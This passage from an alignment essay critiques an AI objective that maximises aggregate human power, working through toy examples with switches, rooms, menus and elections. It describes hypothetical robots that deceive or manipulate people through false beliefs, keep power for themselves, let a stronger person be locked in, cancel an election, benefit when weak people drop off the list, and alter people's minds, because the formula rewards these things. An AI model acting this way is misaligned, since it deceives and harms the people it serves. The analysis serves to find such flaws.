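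Heitzig and Potham suggest that the better outcome might justify the manipulation. More generally, they say such effects occur only when they increase aggregate human power as the formula measures it, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. That reply works only if the formula already captures everything that matters about power, which they doubt. *Who's in Charge?* uses a different notion of empowerment, centered on people's alignment with their own values. It warns that an AI may disempower users by substituting its own value judgments for theirs, even if its intentions are good. By that standard, a robot that manages people through false beliefs could disempower them even while making their goals easier to attain.

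They also propose a remedy: subtracting a penalty for the gap between what people believe about one another and what the robot predicts. This would give the robot a reason to share its predictions. If the penalty is finite, the robot would still benefit from telling a sufficiently useful lie. The penalty also covers only beliefs about other people's behaviour, not, for example, false beliefs about the robot.

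### Power that the formula leaves out

#### The robot's own power

Both papers aim to manage the balance of power between humans and AI systems, but $P$ includes only human power. In the basic version of the example with boxes of switches, each switch controls one aspect of the world, and the person can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. The robot hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing over switches the person can't use would delay the next box. If each box has ten switches and four are readable, then after five boxes the person controls 20 aspects of the world and the robot controls 30.

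In the basic example, the robot doesn't use its switches because it doesn't know how the person would want them set. It would flip them if it had to do so to get the next box. Heitzig and Potham consider it debatable whether the robot's control of the switches is a problem when human power grows at the same time. Their view is reasonable as long as the robot keeps following the objective, but the more switches it has kept, the more dangerous a malfunction would be. As a safeguard, they suggest having the robot plan for its own possible corruption, which would at least make it take this risk into account.

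#### Power over other people

Heitzig and Potham say they did not investigate people's ability to influence other people's power. They expect inequality aversion to make the robot especially reluctant to give anyone the means to harm others. This expectation seems right when the potential victim is no better off than the person who would receive those means, but it can fail when the victim is better off.

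Suppose Ada can reach 8 rooms and Ben 32. The robot can give Ada a switch that locks Ben in the room he is in, which adds one possible goal to her eight. If all nine goals are equally likely, and she uses the switch only when her goal is to lock him in, Ben can reach any other room with probability 8/9. With $\zeta=2$ and $\xi=1$, Ada's penalty falls from 0.125 to 0.111 and Ben's rises from 0.031 to 0.039. The total falls, so the robot gives her the switch. If Ben could reach only 8 rooms, the total would rise and the robot would not give her the switch. The formula treats the switch as a transfer of power from a stronger person to a weaker one, although Ada gains only the ability to lock Ben in.

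#### What people can do together

The formula also counts only what individuals can attain. In a close election between two candidates, a single vote is unlikely to matter, so each outcome has about a 50% chance whatever a given voter wants. With $\zeta=2$ and these two outcomes as the only goals, every voter has −1 bit of power. If the robot cancelled the election and appointed one of the candidates, that outcome would be certain and every voter would have 0 bits. Cancelling the election would therefore raise the score, ignoring any other effects. The 2026 requirement that some goal always holds changes the numbers, but cancelling would still raise the score.

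Also assigning power to groups, as the 2026 paper suggests, could correct this. As a group, the voters can bring about either result, so they have 1 bit of power, which they would lose if the robot made the appointment. But 30 people can form more than a billion groups, so a designer would have to decide which ones to include.

#### Who is on the list

The sum covers a fixed list of humans, and Heitzig and Potham expect that deciding who counts as human will be difficult in very large applications. Anyone missing from the list has a weight of zero, as bystanders do when an assistant serves only its user. Everyone on the list adds a penalty, so the total improves if someone drops off. In the building example, plan 1 has a total penalty of 1.094 with the locked-in person on the list and 0.094 without them. A system that updated its list as people died or stopped counting as human would have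 an incentive to let this happen to the weakest people. Leaving the dead on the list with a large penalty would remove that incentive.

The same question arises in the essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, which argues that a safe AI needs only to empower humans. The essay allows that an AI might empower animals or more abstract agents, depending on how broadly it recognises agency. According to the essay, an AI that empowers only particular people may try to end reproduction, but a broader target, such as humanity in general, weakens this tendency.

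### Objections to power as a target

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* argues for maximising people's power because nearly all long-term goals require it. An AI that did this would therefore serve people's long-term interests without a detailed model of their values. Commenters object that such an AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them. The author accepts that a long horizon favours saving, and suggests either using a discount rate closer to people's own or relying on learned human values for the short term. Either change brings back some of the preference information that the method was meant to do without.

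Heitzig and Potham suggest a similar compromise. Their robot would start out not knowing people's goals, form beliefs about them from what people do, and weight the possible goals accordingly. How quickly it learned would determine how much it behaved like an ordinary assistant. With several people, the accuracy of these beliefs would also affect fairness, because the robot could overestimate the power of someone whose goals it misread.

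Another objection is that a person can become more effective by becoming a different person. One commenter asks how an empowerment formula distinguishes an AI that gives a person resources from one that brainwashes them into acquiring more. The essay's author answers that an AI more capable than humans would find it easier to produce the wealth itself. This answer depends only on which option is easier, so it gives no protection when changing the person is easy.

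Heitzig and Potham's measure could create the same incentive, since people who choose more consistently have more power. With the menu of 19 items, raising the person's rationality parameter $\beta_h$ from 3 to 4 raises their success rate from 53% to 75% and their power by about one bit. The robot could achieve this by teaching the person or by altering their mind, and the formula scores both the same. Heitzig and Potham's intuition is that the robot would teach people useful skills and provide information, but they haven't tested this.

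Any measure can also go wrong under heavy optimisation. The essay's author argues that empowerment is unusually robust, because the best plans for most goals converge on it over long horizons. Heitzig and Potham don't claim this for their measure. They soften the robot's policy and also call for independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to make the whole approach fail. Their caution is better supported, because the convergence theorems have limits.

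An appendix also describes a more modest use of the measure, as a limit instead of a goal. The robot would help a particular person with what that person actually wants, but only through actions that are not expected to reduce aggregate human power in the long run. At $\xi=1$, a robot under this limit could open the new wing under plan 2 at a resident's request but would have to refuse plan 1. It would have no reason to hoard options on anyone's behalf or deceive people to get a higher score. But the limit applies only to the total, so in a larger building, ten people's gain from a new wing could offset one person's loss from being locked in a room.
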